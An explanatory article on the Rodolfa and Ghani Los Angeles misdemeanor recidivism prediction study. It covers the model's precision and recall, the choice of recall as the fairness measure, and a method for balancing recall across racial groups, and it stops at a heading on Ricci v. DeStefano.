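# The Los Angeles misdemeanor study by Rodolfa, Ghani and colleagues: fair prediction for social services

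## The Los Angeles program and how well its model predicted

The Los Angeles misdemeanor study is applied research on fairness in machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict new cases. Kit Rodolfa, Rayid Ghani and four co-authors published it in January 2020 as *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions*. They had built a model for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office that ranked people by how likely they were to return to the criminal justice system within six months. Staff could then prepare a social service plan for each of the 150 people at the top of the ranking, to have ready if the person did return.

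The work began at the University of Chicago and moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where Ghani now holds a joint post in machine learning and public policy. Jamie Larson, one of the co-authors, directed the City Attorney's Office's Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit (R2D2), which was to use the predictions.

Researchers discuss the study mainly because a high score was meant to lead to an offer of help, whereas most of the public argument over prediction in criminal justice concerns scores that judges consult when they decide whom to detain. The Los Angeles team therefore had to work out what a fair distribution of help would look like, and how much accuracy it would have to give up to achieve it. Rodolfa, Ghani and Hemank Lamba went on to test the common assumption that making a system fairer makes it less accurate, as Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2021.

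### Why the plans had to come first

A misdemeanor is a lesser crime, such as trespassing or petty theft. The Los Angeles City Attorney prosecutes misdemeanors and infractions committed within the city, according to *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR* (Labriola, Sobol and colleagues, 2023). In 2014, California voters passed Proposition 47, which changed that caseload by turning many felonies into misdemeanors. Mike Feuer, then the City Attorney, was looking for new approaches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Los Angeles prosecutor tries to keep addicts out of court* (2020). Few people went to jail for these offenses, but most came away with a longer record and worse prospects, and many were arrested again. Larson, who had worked in health services in San Francisco before law school, told the newspaper that she became a lawyer because she had seen how much power prosecutors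 have.

R2D2 was the office's attempt to use that power differently. The unit was meant to connect people who repeatedly faced minor charges with treatment, housing or other services, and to settle their cases on that basis. *FY 2019-23 Proposition 47 Grant Funding Acceptance* (2019), a funding packet that the office's chief of staff, Leela Kapur, sent to the city council, lists Larson as the unit's director and places the unit in the branch for criminal and special litigation.

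Misdemeanor cases move so quickly that a prosecutor with a heavy caseload has little chance to look up someone's earlier cases, learn about an addiction or untreated illness, and arrange a place in a program before decisions are due. The office's records made this harder because they did not reliably link one person's cases, so someone on their fifth case could appear to be new.

So R2D2 proposed to do the work beforehand. Staff would choose people who were likely to return, study their histories and write a plan for each one. If the person returned, whoever handled the new case could act on the plan at once. The plan could lead to diversion, in which the person takes up services and the case leaves ordinary prosecution, to a conditional plea agreement, whose terms depend on the person using those services, or to a stayed sentence, which the court holds back while the person uses them. If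 the person never returned, the plan would go unused. Writing such plans takes many staff hours, so the list had to be short.

R2D2 also created LA DOOR, a better-known program that is easy to confuse with this one. LA DOOR sends nurses, therapists and caseworkers to street encampments and other places with heavy drug use, and it finds most of its clients by approaching them in person. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office's *Criminal Justice* page, which lists LA DOOR among several R2D2 projects, describes its clients as people at "elevated risk of returning" on a new misdemeanor, which sounds like the model's output. Labriola and colleagues evaluated LA DOOR's street outreach, using data on 1,102 clients, so their results are not evidence about the model or the advance plans.

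### The terms for right and wrong predictions

In this study, a *return* means a new jail booking or a new City Attorney case within six months of the prediction. Each person is either selected for a plan or not, and then either returns or does not, which gives four possible results.

| | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected** | Correct: a plan is ready | False positive: the plan goes unused |
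| **Not selected** | False negative: no plan is ready | Correct: no plan was needed |

Three rates follow from the table. The *base rate*, which Rodolfa and colleagues call prevalence, is the share of all the people under consideration who return. *Precision* is the share of the selected people who return, so it measures how much of the staff's effort goes to plans that somebody will use. *Recall* is, among the people who return, the share R2D2 had selected, so it measures how much of the need the list covers. Rodolfa and colleagues later used recall to judge fairness.

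A short list drawn from a huge population can have excellent precision but recall close to zero, because most of the people who return could never have fit on the list. This happened in Los Angeles, as the numbers below show.

### From case files to a ranked list

The office gave the researchers an extract from its case management system with 2,456,365 cases from 1995 to 2017. To predict whether a person would return, the team first had to work out which cases belonged to the same person. It used probabilistic matching, which compares identifying details such as names and dates of birth across records, estimates how likely two records are to describe the same person, and joins them if the likelihood is high enough. Two records can therefore be matched even if a surname is misspelled in one of them. The matching yielded 1,531,534 people, with an average of about 1.6 cases each.

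All the later analysis depends on this matching. If the software misses a link, one person with four cases could appear as two people with two cases each, and both would look less likely to return than the real person is. A false link merges different people's records, creating a repeat defendant who does not exist. These errors also affect the outcome used to judge the model, because a return is counted only if the software links the new record to the old ones.

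Rodolfa and colleagues then narrowed the population to people with more than one prior interaction with the system, because R2D2 was meant to help people who cycle in and out on minor charges. This left 415,614 people, a little over a quarter of everyone in the linked records.

For each of them the team computed a set of features, or model inputs, summarizing the person's record as it stood on the day of the prediction, such as how often and how recently they had come into the system and on what kinds of charges. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, turned these features into a score. Each tree sorts people through a sequence of yes-or-no questions (more than three bookings in the past year? a drug charge among them?) until it reaches a group of past cases that resemble the person in question. The tree's estimate is the share of that group who returned. A single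 tree tends to fit chance patterns in the data, so a random forest grows each tree from a different random sample of the records, allows it only a random handful of features at each question, and averages the results. Only the first 150 names mattered to R2D2, so it needed the order to be right at the very top but didn't need the scores to be exact probabilities.

The team tested its models on later periods than the ones it had trained them on. Testing on a random portion of the data, a more common approach, would have been misleading here because records from 2016 would have helped to predict outcomes in 2013, and no office has future records to work with. The system also changes over time. Proposition 47 altered what counted as a misdemeanor partway through the data, and a model trained on records from after the change would have looked better prepared for it than it could really have been.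 To match the position R2D2 would be in, the researchers pick a date, hide everything after it, train on outcomes that were already complete by then, rank everyone, take the top 150, and look at what those people did in the following six months.

### 109 of 150, then 104 of 150

For the first half of 2017, the base rate among the 415,614 eligible people was 4.4%. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 109 returned, a precision of 73%.

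The 73% figure is impressive because the base rate was so low. If R2D2 had picked 150 people at random, it could have expected six or seven of them to return, so the model's list was about sixteen times as good as chance. But an office could also do far better than chance without machine learning, by sorting people by their number of recent bookings. The 73% shows that the list was good, but not how much of that was due to the random forest and how much to the fact that people with many recent bookings tend to be booked again.

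Recall was much lower than precision. At a base rate of 4.4%, roughly 18,300 eligible people returned in those six months, and the list included 109 of them, about 0.6%. Even a perfect list of 150 would have included only 0.8%, so the low recall reflects the size of the program rather than a fault in the model. Nearly everyone who returned would still have had no plan waiting. With so few places, who gets one is a serious question, and overall precision does not show whether the places went evenly to different racial and ethnic groups.

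The second test is more convincing because the team made its predictions for the second half of 2017 before it had the records for that period. When the records arrived, 104 of the 150 selected people (69%) had returned. Researchers who already have the outcome data can unintentionally overstate a model's accuracy by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best on the test period, since part of its lead is luck. The team could not have done this without the records. The drop from 73% to 69% is also small. With lists of 150, chance alone can move the share by about seven points in either direction, so the two results are compatible with a model that did not get any worse.

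Some of the same researchers had earlier built a similar model with Johnson County, Kansas (Salomon, Bauman and colleagues, 2017). They selected 200 people who had been in contact with both mental health services and the criminal justice system, and predicted jail bookings over the following year with 51% precision. The Los Angeles model appeared to do better, and over a shorter period, but the two results are only loosely comparable. The Johnson County population was defined by its use of mental health care, only jail bookings counted as the outcome, and precision means little without the base rate.

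### Bookings are not crimes

Both tests measure whether the people at the top of the ranking later appeared in the records again. That depends partly on what a person did and partly on where officers patrol, what they look for and whom they decide to arrest. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that bookings are a poor stand-in for crime.

Statisticians call this problem label bias, meaning that the outcome in the data (the label) differs systematically from the outcome people care about. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a simple example. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, and where people live has little effect on how they behave. The person in the heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer offenses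 there to build up the same record. A model trained on arrests will still rate that person as the higher risk, which is correct for future arrests but backwards for future crime.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the size of the distortion. They computed the scores that four risk assessment tools in current use would give to people in arrest records from Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people of similar age, sex and arrest history. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how often each type of offense leads to an arrest in each group, used those rates to work out the likely number of offenses, and added the missing offenses to the records. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.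 The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because the data are partly simulated and the study applied national survey rates to a single county. The wider gap is what one would expect if some groups are more likely than others to be arrested for the same offense.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a legal paper, makes the same distinction. It describes COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, as unbiased in predicting who will be rearrested but biased in predicting who will reoffend.

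This damages the Los Angeles results less than it would damage a tool for detaining people, at least as far as accuracy goes. A judge who consults a risk score wants to know whether someone is dangerous, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of that. R2D2 wanted to know who would be back, since that was when a plan would be useful. Someone who is booked again because the police patrol the block every night still needs the plan, and arguably has a better claim to it than most. A return is therefore close to the real outcome of interest, although some bookings never become City Attorney cases and would give the office no occasion to use a plan. Nobody should read the list of 150 as a list of the people most likely to commit crimes in Los Angeles, but an official who came across it later could easily do so.

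### Risk is not the same as benefit

Neither test measured whether the plans helped anyone, because neither compared people who had a plan with similar people who didn't. Rodolfa and colleagues assumed the plans would help, without testing this.

The people most likely to return are not necessarily the people whom a plan would help most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) has notation for the difference. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome without the intervention, Y(1) the outcome with it, and X everything the records hold about that person. Risk is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention, and the effect of intervening is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected change in that outcome. Suppose a plan would lower one man's chance of another arrest from 90% to 88% and a second man's from 50% to 20%. A ranking by risk would put the first man ahead,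 even though the plan would help the second man much more.

Staff use a plan only after the person has returned, so it cannot prevent the return that the model predicts. It can affect only how that case ends and whether another follows. Plans could have been useful for the 109 people who returned in early 2017. To learn what effect the plans would have had, R2D2 would have had to follow people whose plans it used, along with similar people who returned and went through ordinary prosecution, and see which of them came back again.

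## Why the authors judged fairness by who was left out

R2D2 had only 150 places on its list and more than 18,000 people would return, so it had to leave out nearly everyone who could have benefited from a plan. Rodolfa and colleagues wanted to know whether it would leave out some racial and ethnic groups more than others. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and a list can do well on one and badly on another. The team chose among them by asking who would be worse off when the model made a mistake.

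### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared defendants' scores on COMPAS, the commercial tool used in American courts, with their later arrests. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had not received a higher-risk score. The teaching slides *Bias and fairness of ML models* credit these percentages to Rodolfa, Ghani and their colleague Pedro Saleiro.

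Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that a high score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. The figures in the slides also support this. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

Both sides had their numbers right. The numbers conflict because Black defendants in the data had a higher base rate of rearrest, and one equation ties the base rate to the error rates:

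false positive rate = recall × [(1 − precision) / precision] × [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score flags. Suppose a score has 60% precision and 60% recall in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest. The score correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 others, or 40% of the 500 people without a new arrest. In the second group, 250 people have a new arrest. The score correctly flags 150 of them and wrongly flags 100 others, or about 13% of the 750 people without a new arrest. The score is equally precise in both groups, but people without a new arrest are three times as likely to be flagged in the first group. Hao (2019) and a co-author explained for general readers that no algorithm can be racially fair by every measure when arrest rates differ in this way.

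Someone has to decide which mistakes matter most. A judge who detains people because of a high score is making *punitive use* of a prediction, using it to decide who bears a burden. The main worry then is the false positive, someone who is detained but would have caused no trouble. R2D2 planned an *assistive use*, in which it would use predictions to decide who gets help. In that case, the person with a grievance is the false negative, who needed help and did not get it.

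In Los Angeles a false positive was especially harmless because the plan would go unused. R2D2 would lose the hours spent writing it, but Rodolfa and colleagues treated that loss as a matter of efficiency, with little bearing on fairness.

### A decision tree for choosing a measure

The study sets out this reasoning as a decision tree, which grew out of an earlier project. *Aequitas* (2018), by Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues including Rodolfa and Ghani, described free software that compares a model's error rates for each group with those of a reference group. Data scientists and officials who tried the software complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on which to use, so the team worked with policymakers to design the Fairness Tree.

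The user of the tree first decides whether the intervention will hurt people or help them, which determines whether to count false positives or false negatives. The user then decides which people to count those errors among. The table below lists the main measures in the terms of the Los Angeles study.

| Errors as a share of | Punitive use: count false positives | Assistive use: count false negatives |
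|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | False positives divided by group size | False negatives divided by group size |
| People with the same decision | False discovery rate: of those selected, the share who do not return | False omission rate: of those not selected, the share who return |
| People with the same outcome | False positive rate: of those who do not return, the share selected | False negative rate: of those who return, the share not selected |

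The rows matter because they correspond to different people's complaints. Saleiro and colleagues give housing inspections that can end in fines as an example of a punitive use. A city worried about the landlords it inspects would look at the false discovery rate, the share of inspections that find nothing wrong, while a city worried about law-abiding landlords in general would look at the false positive rate, their chance of being inspected.

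For assistive uses, the choice of fairness measure also depends on how many of the people in need the program can reach. A program that can reach only a small fraction of them should compare recall between groups.

The tree works best when an intervention clearly helps or clearly hurts people, but many interventions are harder to classify. Saleiro and colleagues also audited a system that flagged police officers at risk of harmful encounters with the public, so that their department could offer training or counseling. An officer might welcome or resent this, and the team checked both kinds of error. *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng's later interactive version from Carnegie Mellon, advises users who cannot answer a question to follow both branches to the end and then rank the measures they reach. That is probably the best way to use the tree, since its questions are about values, which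 a diagram cannot settle.

### What a list of 150 does to the measures

The false omission rate would be a natural choice for an assistive program, but here it depends almost entirely on how often people return and hardly at all on whom R2D2 selects. In the first half of 2017, 18,374 eligible people returned and the list included 109 of them. The other 18,265 were among the 415,464 people not selected, so the false omission rate was 4.40%, against a base rate of 4.42%. The rate would have been 4.39% with a perfect list and 4.42% with a list that had no correct names.

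The researchers had previously chosen a different measure, the false omission rate, in one of the audits by Saleiro and colleagues. That audit is evidently of the same model. It does not name the city, but the 150 places, the 73% precision and the 4.4% base rate all match. The false omission rate was 5.6% for Black people, 4.4% for Hispanic people and 3.5% for white people, and the researchers reported the gaps as bias in the model. But because so few people were selected, these rates are within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the groups' base rates, and they would have been much the same if the 150 people had been chosen at random.

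That audit includes a comparison that the 2020 study lacks. The city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had come into the system, reached 43% precision, 30 percentage points below the model.

The false negative rate has a different weakness. Recall was about 0.6%, so the false negative rate was about 99.4% overall and will be close to 100% for any group. Many auditors apply an "80% rule", under which a group passes if its rate is between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. If one group had a recall of 0.8% and another had nobody on the list, their false negative rates would be 99.2% and 100%, and the program would easily pass despite having excluded the second group entirely.

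Recall is 100% minus the false negative rate, but it shows differences between groups more clearly. If one group's recall is 0.8% and another's is 0.4%, people in the first group who return are twice as likely to have a plan waiting as those in the second. The corresponding false negative rates, 99.2% and 99.6%, look almost the same. Rodolfa and colleagues chose recall partly for this reason.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) points out that precision determines overall recall when the population and list length are fixed, because both depend on the number of correct names on the list. Recall therefore adds information only when it is compared between groups.

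### Equality of opportunity

Comparing recall also has a justification that does not depend on convenient ratios. In 2016 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed a standard they called equality of opportunity. It applies where a decision gives people something they want, and it requires that those who qualify have the same chance of getting it whatever group they belong to. In Los Angeles, qualifying means returning, so the standard is

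P(selected | returned, group A) = P(selected | returned, group B)

Each side of the equation is a group's recall. If the two recalls are equal, the people who return and already have a plan will have the same mix of groups as everyone who returns. Rodolfa and colleagues thought this was a reasonable minimum for a program that could not serve everyone.

Judging fairness by who was left out differs from giving each group an equal chance of being on the list. The 2018 audit found that 0.055% of eligible Black people were in the top 150, compared with 0.028% of eligible white people. Whether that twofold difference is too large or too small depends on how many people in each group could benefit from a plan. Black people in the data also returned more often. When Rodolfa and colleagues accounted for this by comparing recall, they found that it was about equal for the two groups.

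The standard can be no better than its definition of who is in need. Someone with a serious addiction who never gets arrested does not count, however much treatment might help. Equal recall will also send more plans to groups whom the police arrest more readily for the same conduct. This would compound the injustice of unequal arrests if the predictions were used to punish people, but here it gives those groups more help, provided that the plans are useful.

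### Whether selection helps people

Rodolfa and colleagues state this assumption and base it on long conversations with the City Attorney's Office and on research into why people return to the criminal justice system. They also cite evaluations of diversion programs, which have generally found that participants spend less time in jail and use more services, without added danger to the public. They say R2D2 should test the assumption "rigorously and regularly" once the program is running and that, if it proves wrong, someone would have to review the ethics of the whole project.

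Judging fairness by who was left out assumes that being on the list helps people, and there are good reasons to test that assumption. A prosecutor's office would hold the list, and its offers come with conditions. Someone who accepts a conditional plea and then misses treatment can face the sentence they had hoped to avoid. The offer may still be worth accepting for someone who would otherwise have gone to jail, but it is a new burden for someone whose case the office would have dropped. Linking records could also work against people, because the gaps in the old records, which hid their need for help, may also have led to some leniency.

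If the plans turned out to be a burden, switching to the measures on the punitive side of the tree would not solve the problem. Those measures count false positives, and in Los Angeles a false positive has no new case and so is not subject to the plan. The burden would fall on the people the model correctly flagged. High recall, which means good coverage when the plans help, would then leave more of the people who return worse off.

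Selection might also carry a stigma, a concern critics have raised about programs that predict which students will drop out. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that staff do not contact anyone to say a computer flagged them, and that the office would ideally prepare such plans for every defendant. This is a fair answer about the person's own feelings and their neighbors' opinions, but it is less convincing about the prosecutor, who opens a file and learns that the defendant was among the 150 people rated most likely to return.

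The most serious objection is that someone could use the scores to punish people. The researchers acknowledge this risk if the wrong agency gets hold of the model, and say they worked closely with the organizations involved to prevent it. But that safeguard depends on the people in charge, because nothing in the model restricts it to helping people. Its most useful inputs were age, the number of recent priors and the time since the last contact with the criminal justice system, which one would also expect in a tool for setting bail.

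### Mayson and Harcourt on helping people by risk score

Rodolfa and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Sandra Mayson and Bernard Harcourt, who they say seem to see fewer ethical problems in supportive uses of prediction. That reading is right about Mayson but doubtful about Harcourt.

Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), compares prediction to a mirror. If the past was racially unequal, an accurate forecast will be unequal too, and a judge who relies on instinct draws on the same past with less precision. She concludes that the response to risk is what should change. A risk score estimates what will happen if nothing changes, and unlike a finding of guilt, it gives the state no reason to punish. Since the risk of arrest comes largely from disadvantage, restraining people because they are high-risk adds to the conditions that made them so. If a high score brought support instead, she writes,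 a higher false positive rate among Black defendants "would be less of a concern."

Mayson's main example is a federal court program in Philadelphia for people leaving prison, where judges and volunteers help participants find housing, work and treatment. It accepts only people with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were arrested again or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not enroll. The gap is encouraging, but people who join may be more determined to stay out of trouble than those who don't. Mayson, who discloses that she once volunteered there, also says there is very little evidence about which interventions reduce an individual's risk.

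She also acknowledges that support can disappear. In a policing strategy called focused deterrence, officers are supposed to offer social services to the people most likely to be involved in violence while threatening them with harsher penalties for even small offenses. In practice, she writes, "the carrot tends to get lost," partly because few people in the criminal justice system are trained in social work. The Los Angeles plans at least came from a unit set up to arrange services.

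In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), Harcourt rejects risk tools "even for progressive ends." He was writing about proposals to shrink prison populations by releasing low-risk inmates early. Risk scores rely heavily on criminal history, which is closely tied to race in the United States. His concern, as Marquette Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010) summarizes it, was that white inmates would get a disproportionate share of the releases.

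That argument does not fully apply to Los Angeles, where the benefit went to people with high scores. If criminal history stands in for race, R2D2's list would tend to favor the groups that early release would disadvantage. Another of Harcourt's warnings, from a 2015 essay of the same title, applies more directly. He predicted a "ratchet effect", in which people in high-risk categories suffer growing harm to their jobs, education and families. Something similar could happen in Los Angeles if people on the list broke the terms of their plans and got longer records as a result, which would raise their scores the next time.

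A broader criticism concerns ranking people by criminal risk at all. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), Stevenson and Cox trace this practice to the eugenics movement, which combined bigotry with great confidence that it could perfect society. They do not think these origins automatically condemn the tools in use today. Still, the history is a reason to ask for evidence of a supportive program's results, since the eugenicists also believed they were improving the world.

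### What happened in Los Angeles

When the study appeared in 2020, the City Attorney's Office was installing the system internally and exploring how to use the predictions in its daily work. R2D2 was still active in 2023, when Labriola and colleagues thanked Larson and two others in the unit for helping to evaluate LA DOOR, the unit's outreach program.

The City Attorney's Office chose LA DOOR's outreach sites using drug arrest figures, advice from the police and the number of homeless people in each area. To enroll, a person needed a mental health or substance use problem and a past or current criminal case, which the office verified from its records. Labriola and colleagues do not describe a risk list at any stage, so their evaluation does not test the model. Staff and clients indicated that by the end of the study period, most people came to the program by walking into an office or hearing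 about it from someone they knew, rather than through street outreach.

However, the evaluation shows how hard it is to turn an offer of services into actual help. Of the 1,102 people who enrolled between January 2020 and February 2023, 59% stayed active for at least two months, which the program counts as completion, compared with 73% of an earlier group of clients. Fewer than half of the clients who needed housing got housing services, and about a third of those who needed treatment for substance use got it. In August 2022 the number of transitional beds the program had of its own fell from 29 to eight. R2D2's advance plans would have relied on the same kinds of services, so they would have been of little use to someone who returned when no bed or treatment place was available.

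LA DOOR also barred people from its housing if they had any past gun or arson charge, or a recent charge for violence, though they could still join the program. There may be sound safety reasons for these rules, but they mean that the same history that marks someone as needing support can also disqualify them from the support they need most.

The results on reoffending are hard to interpret. Only 5% of 1,044 clients had a new conviction within twelve months. This figure is not comparable with the return rates in the model study, because many arrests never lead to a conviction and the evaluators had no data on new arrests. Labriola and colleagues had no comparison group, and they say the program was not collecting adequate information on recidivism. Follow-up data on health and housing came mostly from clients who had received services, so the program may look better than it was.

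RAND, which carried out the evaluation, planned a further report on a third group of clients. The City Attorney's Office was also changing how people get into diversion, partly to build a control group from similar cases in other parts of the city where defendants had not been offered diversion. A comparison with that group could begin to test the assumption that Rodolfa and colleagues had to make.

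## Balancing recall across racial and ethnic groups

If R2D2 had taken the 150 people with the highest scores, recall would have been similar for Black and white people and considerably lower for Hispanic people. According to *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions*, recall would have been 0.66% for white people, and the highest for any group would have been 0.81%. People whose race or ethnicity was unknown would also have been underrepresented.

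The study does not explain the gap. One possible cause is the record matching, which relied partly on names and driver's license numbers. If clerks entered Hispanic surnames less consistently, or if fewer Hispanic defendants had a license number on file, the software would have failed to link more of their records, making long histories look short. The records of Hispanic people who return may also contain less information that helps a model predict it.

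Rodolfa and colleagues left the model and its scores alone. They changed how far down each group's ranking R2D2 would go.

### How the algorithm sets the list sizes

The method starts with a past period for which the office knows who returned. Within each group, the software ranks people by score and breaks ties at random. For each person, it then calculates the recall the group would have if its list stopped there. This running recall never falls as the list gets longer. Finally, the software merges the groups into one list, ordered by running recall instead of score, and takes people from the top until the program is full.

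In an invented example with eight places, ten people in group A and five in group B return. Of the seven highest-scoring people in group A, all but the third return. Of the top three in group B, the first and third return. If the eight highest scores overall belong to those seven people from group A and one from group B, seven of the eight people selected return. Precision is high, but recall is 60% in group A and only 20% in group B.

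The merged list looks like this, with A1 as the highest-scoring person in group A, and so on:

| Place | Person | Returns? | Running recall in own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | B1 | Yes | 20% |
| 3 | A2 | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | B2 | No | 20% |
| 5 | A3 | No | 20% |
| 6 | A4 | Yes | 30% |
| 7 | B3 | Yes | 40% |
| 8 | A5 | Yes | 40% |
| No place | A6 | Yes | 50% |
| No place | A7 | Yes | 60% |

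The office now takes five people from group A and three from group B. Recall is 40% in both groups, and six of the eight people return, one fewer than before. B2 and B3 replace A6 and A7, who both return, but of those two replacements only B3 returns. The office has to take B2 to reach B3 because B2 has the higher score and nobody knows in advance which of them will return.

For the same reason, R2D2 could not calculate running recall for new people. It would carry over only the number of places for each group (five and three in the example) and fill them with that group's highest scorers. Rodolfa and colleagues set these numbers using the most recent period with complete outcomes.

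### Equal and proportional recall

Besides equal recall, the researchers offered the City Attorney's Office a more ambitious target, proportional recall, which is higher for groups with higher base rates:

target recall = reference group's recall × (group's base rate / reference group's base rate)

White people were the reference group at 0.66%, and the targets were 0.80% for Hispanic people and 1.04% for Black people. The base rate was therefore about 1.21 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people, and about 1.58 times as high for Black people.

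The case for proportional recall is that it should eventually make the groups' return rates converge. If the plans work equally well for everyone, proportional recall lowers return rates faster in groups where they are higher, while equal recall lowers every group's rate by the same percentage and leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. Rodolfa and colleagues note that someone would have to check whether the plans work equally well across groups.

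With so few places, however, the rates would converge extremely slowly. As an illustration, suppose that every plan R2D2 used worked perfectly, so that nobody who received one ever came back, and that nothing else changed. At the targets above, one round would lower the return rate by 1.04% of its previous level among Black people and by 0.66% among white people. The ratio between the two rates would go from about 1.58 to

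1.58 × (1 − 0.0104) / (1 − 0.0066) ≈ 1.57

With a new list every six months, halving the gap would take decades. Choosing proportional recall on a list this short therefore mostly affects who gets help now, and does very little to reduce disparities in the system.

Proportional recall also shifts places more than its name suggests. The chance that an eligible person is on the list and returns is the group's recall multiplied by its base rate. Under equal recall, that chance is about 1.58 times as high for Black people as for white people. Under proportional recall, it is 1.58 squared, or about 2.5, times as high, because recall is itself proportional to the base rate.

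### Four ways to change the list

R2D2 could reach either target by adding places or by redistributing the 150 it had. The table compares each option with the unadjusted list.

| Option | Places | Who gains places | Who loses places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall, longer list | 218 | Groups with recall below 0.81%, including white and Hispanic people | Nobody |
| Proportional recall, longer list | 228 | Black and Hispanic people | Nobody |
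| Equal recall, same length | 150 | Hispanic people | Black and white people |
| Proportional recall, same length | 150 | Hispanic people | White people; the number of Black people changes little |

The longer lists keep all of the original 150 people, so the drawback is extra work for the staff, who would have to write about 50% more plans. More of those plans would also go unused. The study reports precision only for the lists of 150, but precision for the list of 218 can be estimated from the other figures. If recall is 0.81% in every group, the list includes about 149 of the 18,374 people who returned, for a precision of about 68%. The original list already included 109 of them, so only about 40 of the 68 added people would return.

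If the list stays at 150 people, precision falls from 72.7% to 70.7% under either target, meaning 106 people on the list return instead of 109. Under equal recall, every group's recall would be about 0.58%, down from 0.66% for white people. Black people would also get fewer places than on the unadjusted list, even though their base rate is higher. This may be why the researchers thought the office should also see a proportional option.

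Closing the gap leaves three plans unused, which is a small loss. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest why such losses can be so small. When a program has few places, its cutoff is near the very top of the ranking, where people just below the cutoff return almost as often as people just above it. Swapping some of them therefore has little effect on accuracy.

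Rodolfa and colleagues regarded the choice among these options as a policy judgment and discussed it at length with the City Attorney's Office. They do not say which option the office preferred.

### How reliable the balance is

The reported precision of 72.7% comes from the first half of 2017, and the team evidently used the same period to set the list sizes. Recall on the adjusted lists is therefore even because the algorithm equalized it for those particular people, using outcomes that R2D2 would not have had at the time. The same list sizes would produce less even recall for new people. The team also tested its predictions on the second half of 2017, but Rodolfa and colleagues report that test only for the unadjusted list.

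The estimated loss of precision is less doubtful than the estimated balance in recall. The algorithm is designed to match recall between groups rather than to maximize precision, so reusing the same outcomes should not make precision look much better than it is.

In later work on other programs, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani set list sizes on one cohort and applied them to a later one, a test missing from the Los Angeles study. In data from Johnson County, Kansas, the adjustment consistently brought recall for Black and white people close together. The results for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of each cohort, varied considerably more from one period to the next.

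Small numbers would cause the same problem in Los Angeles. All the groups together had 109 correct selections, and the study's discussion of the gaps includes no margins of error. If a hypothetical 5,000 people in one group returned, a recall of 0.66% would mean that 33 of them were on the list, but by chance alone the number could easily have been 22 or 44. Recall could then be anywhere from 0.44% to 0.88%, a range that includes both the white figure and the highest figure for any group. The shortfall for Hispanic people may well be real, since the researchers call it considerable, but one six-month period is weak evidence for exactly how many places each group should have.

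### The objection to separate cutoffs

If each group has its own list size, it also has its own cutoff score, so a Hispanic person could get a plan with a score that would leave a white person without one.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) made the case for a single cutoff in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They were writing about pretrial detention, where the benefit of preventing violent crime has to be weighed against the cost of locking people up. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. Each detention adds p − c to the total benefit, so a judge maximizes the benefit by detaining everyone for whom p is at least c, whatever their race. Equalizing false positive rates generally requires different cutoffs, such as detaining white defendants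 at a 10% risk and Black defendants only at 20%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that this could substantially reduce public safety in Broward County, Florida. They also valued the single cutoff for its own sake, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

The argument about lost benefit also applies in Los Angeles, but only weakly. Choosing the people with the highest scores produces the most plans that get used, and balancing recall reduced that number by only three out of 109. The argument about a common standard does not depend on the size of the loss. If a white man returns and has no plan, while a Hispanic man with a lower score has one, R2D2 has passed over the white man because of his race.

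Rodolfa and colleagues reply that any attempt to balance fairness against accuracy involves the same trade. Suppose an office chooses the model with slightly lower precision of two because its recall is more even across groups. Someone the more accurate model would have selected now misses out. The office has ignored what it could have known about that person's risk, just as it would with separate cutoffs, but the decision is harder to see.

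They are right that someone loses a place either way, but the two methods treat individuals differently. After choosing a model, an office can apply one rule to everyone, whereas with separate cutoffs it has to look up a person's race to know whether that person qualifies. Many opponents of racial preferences object to exactly that step.

A better defense of separate cutoffs may be that people with equal scores do not always have equal risk. If the software missed more of Hispanic people's earlier cases, a Hispanic person with a slightly lower score could be as likely to return as a white person with a higher one, and a lower cutoff would correct the error. The team could have checked this by comparing how often people with the same score returned in each group, but the study does not include that comparison.

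### The dispute over *Ricci v. DeStefano*

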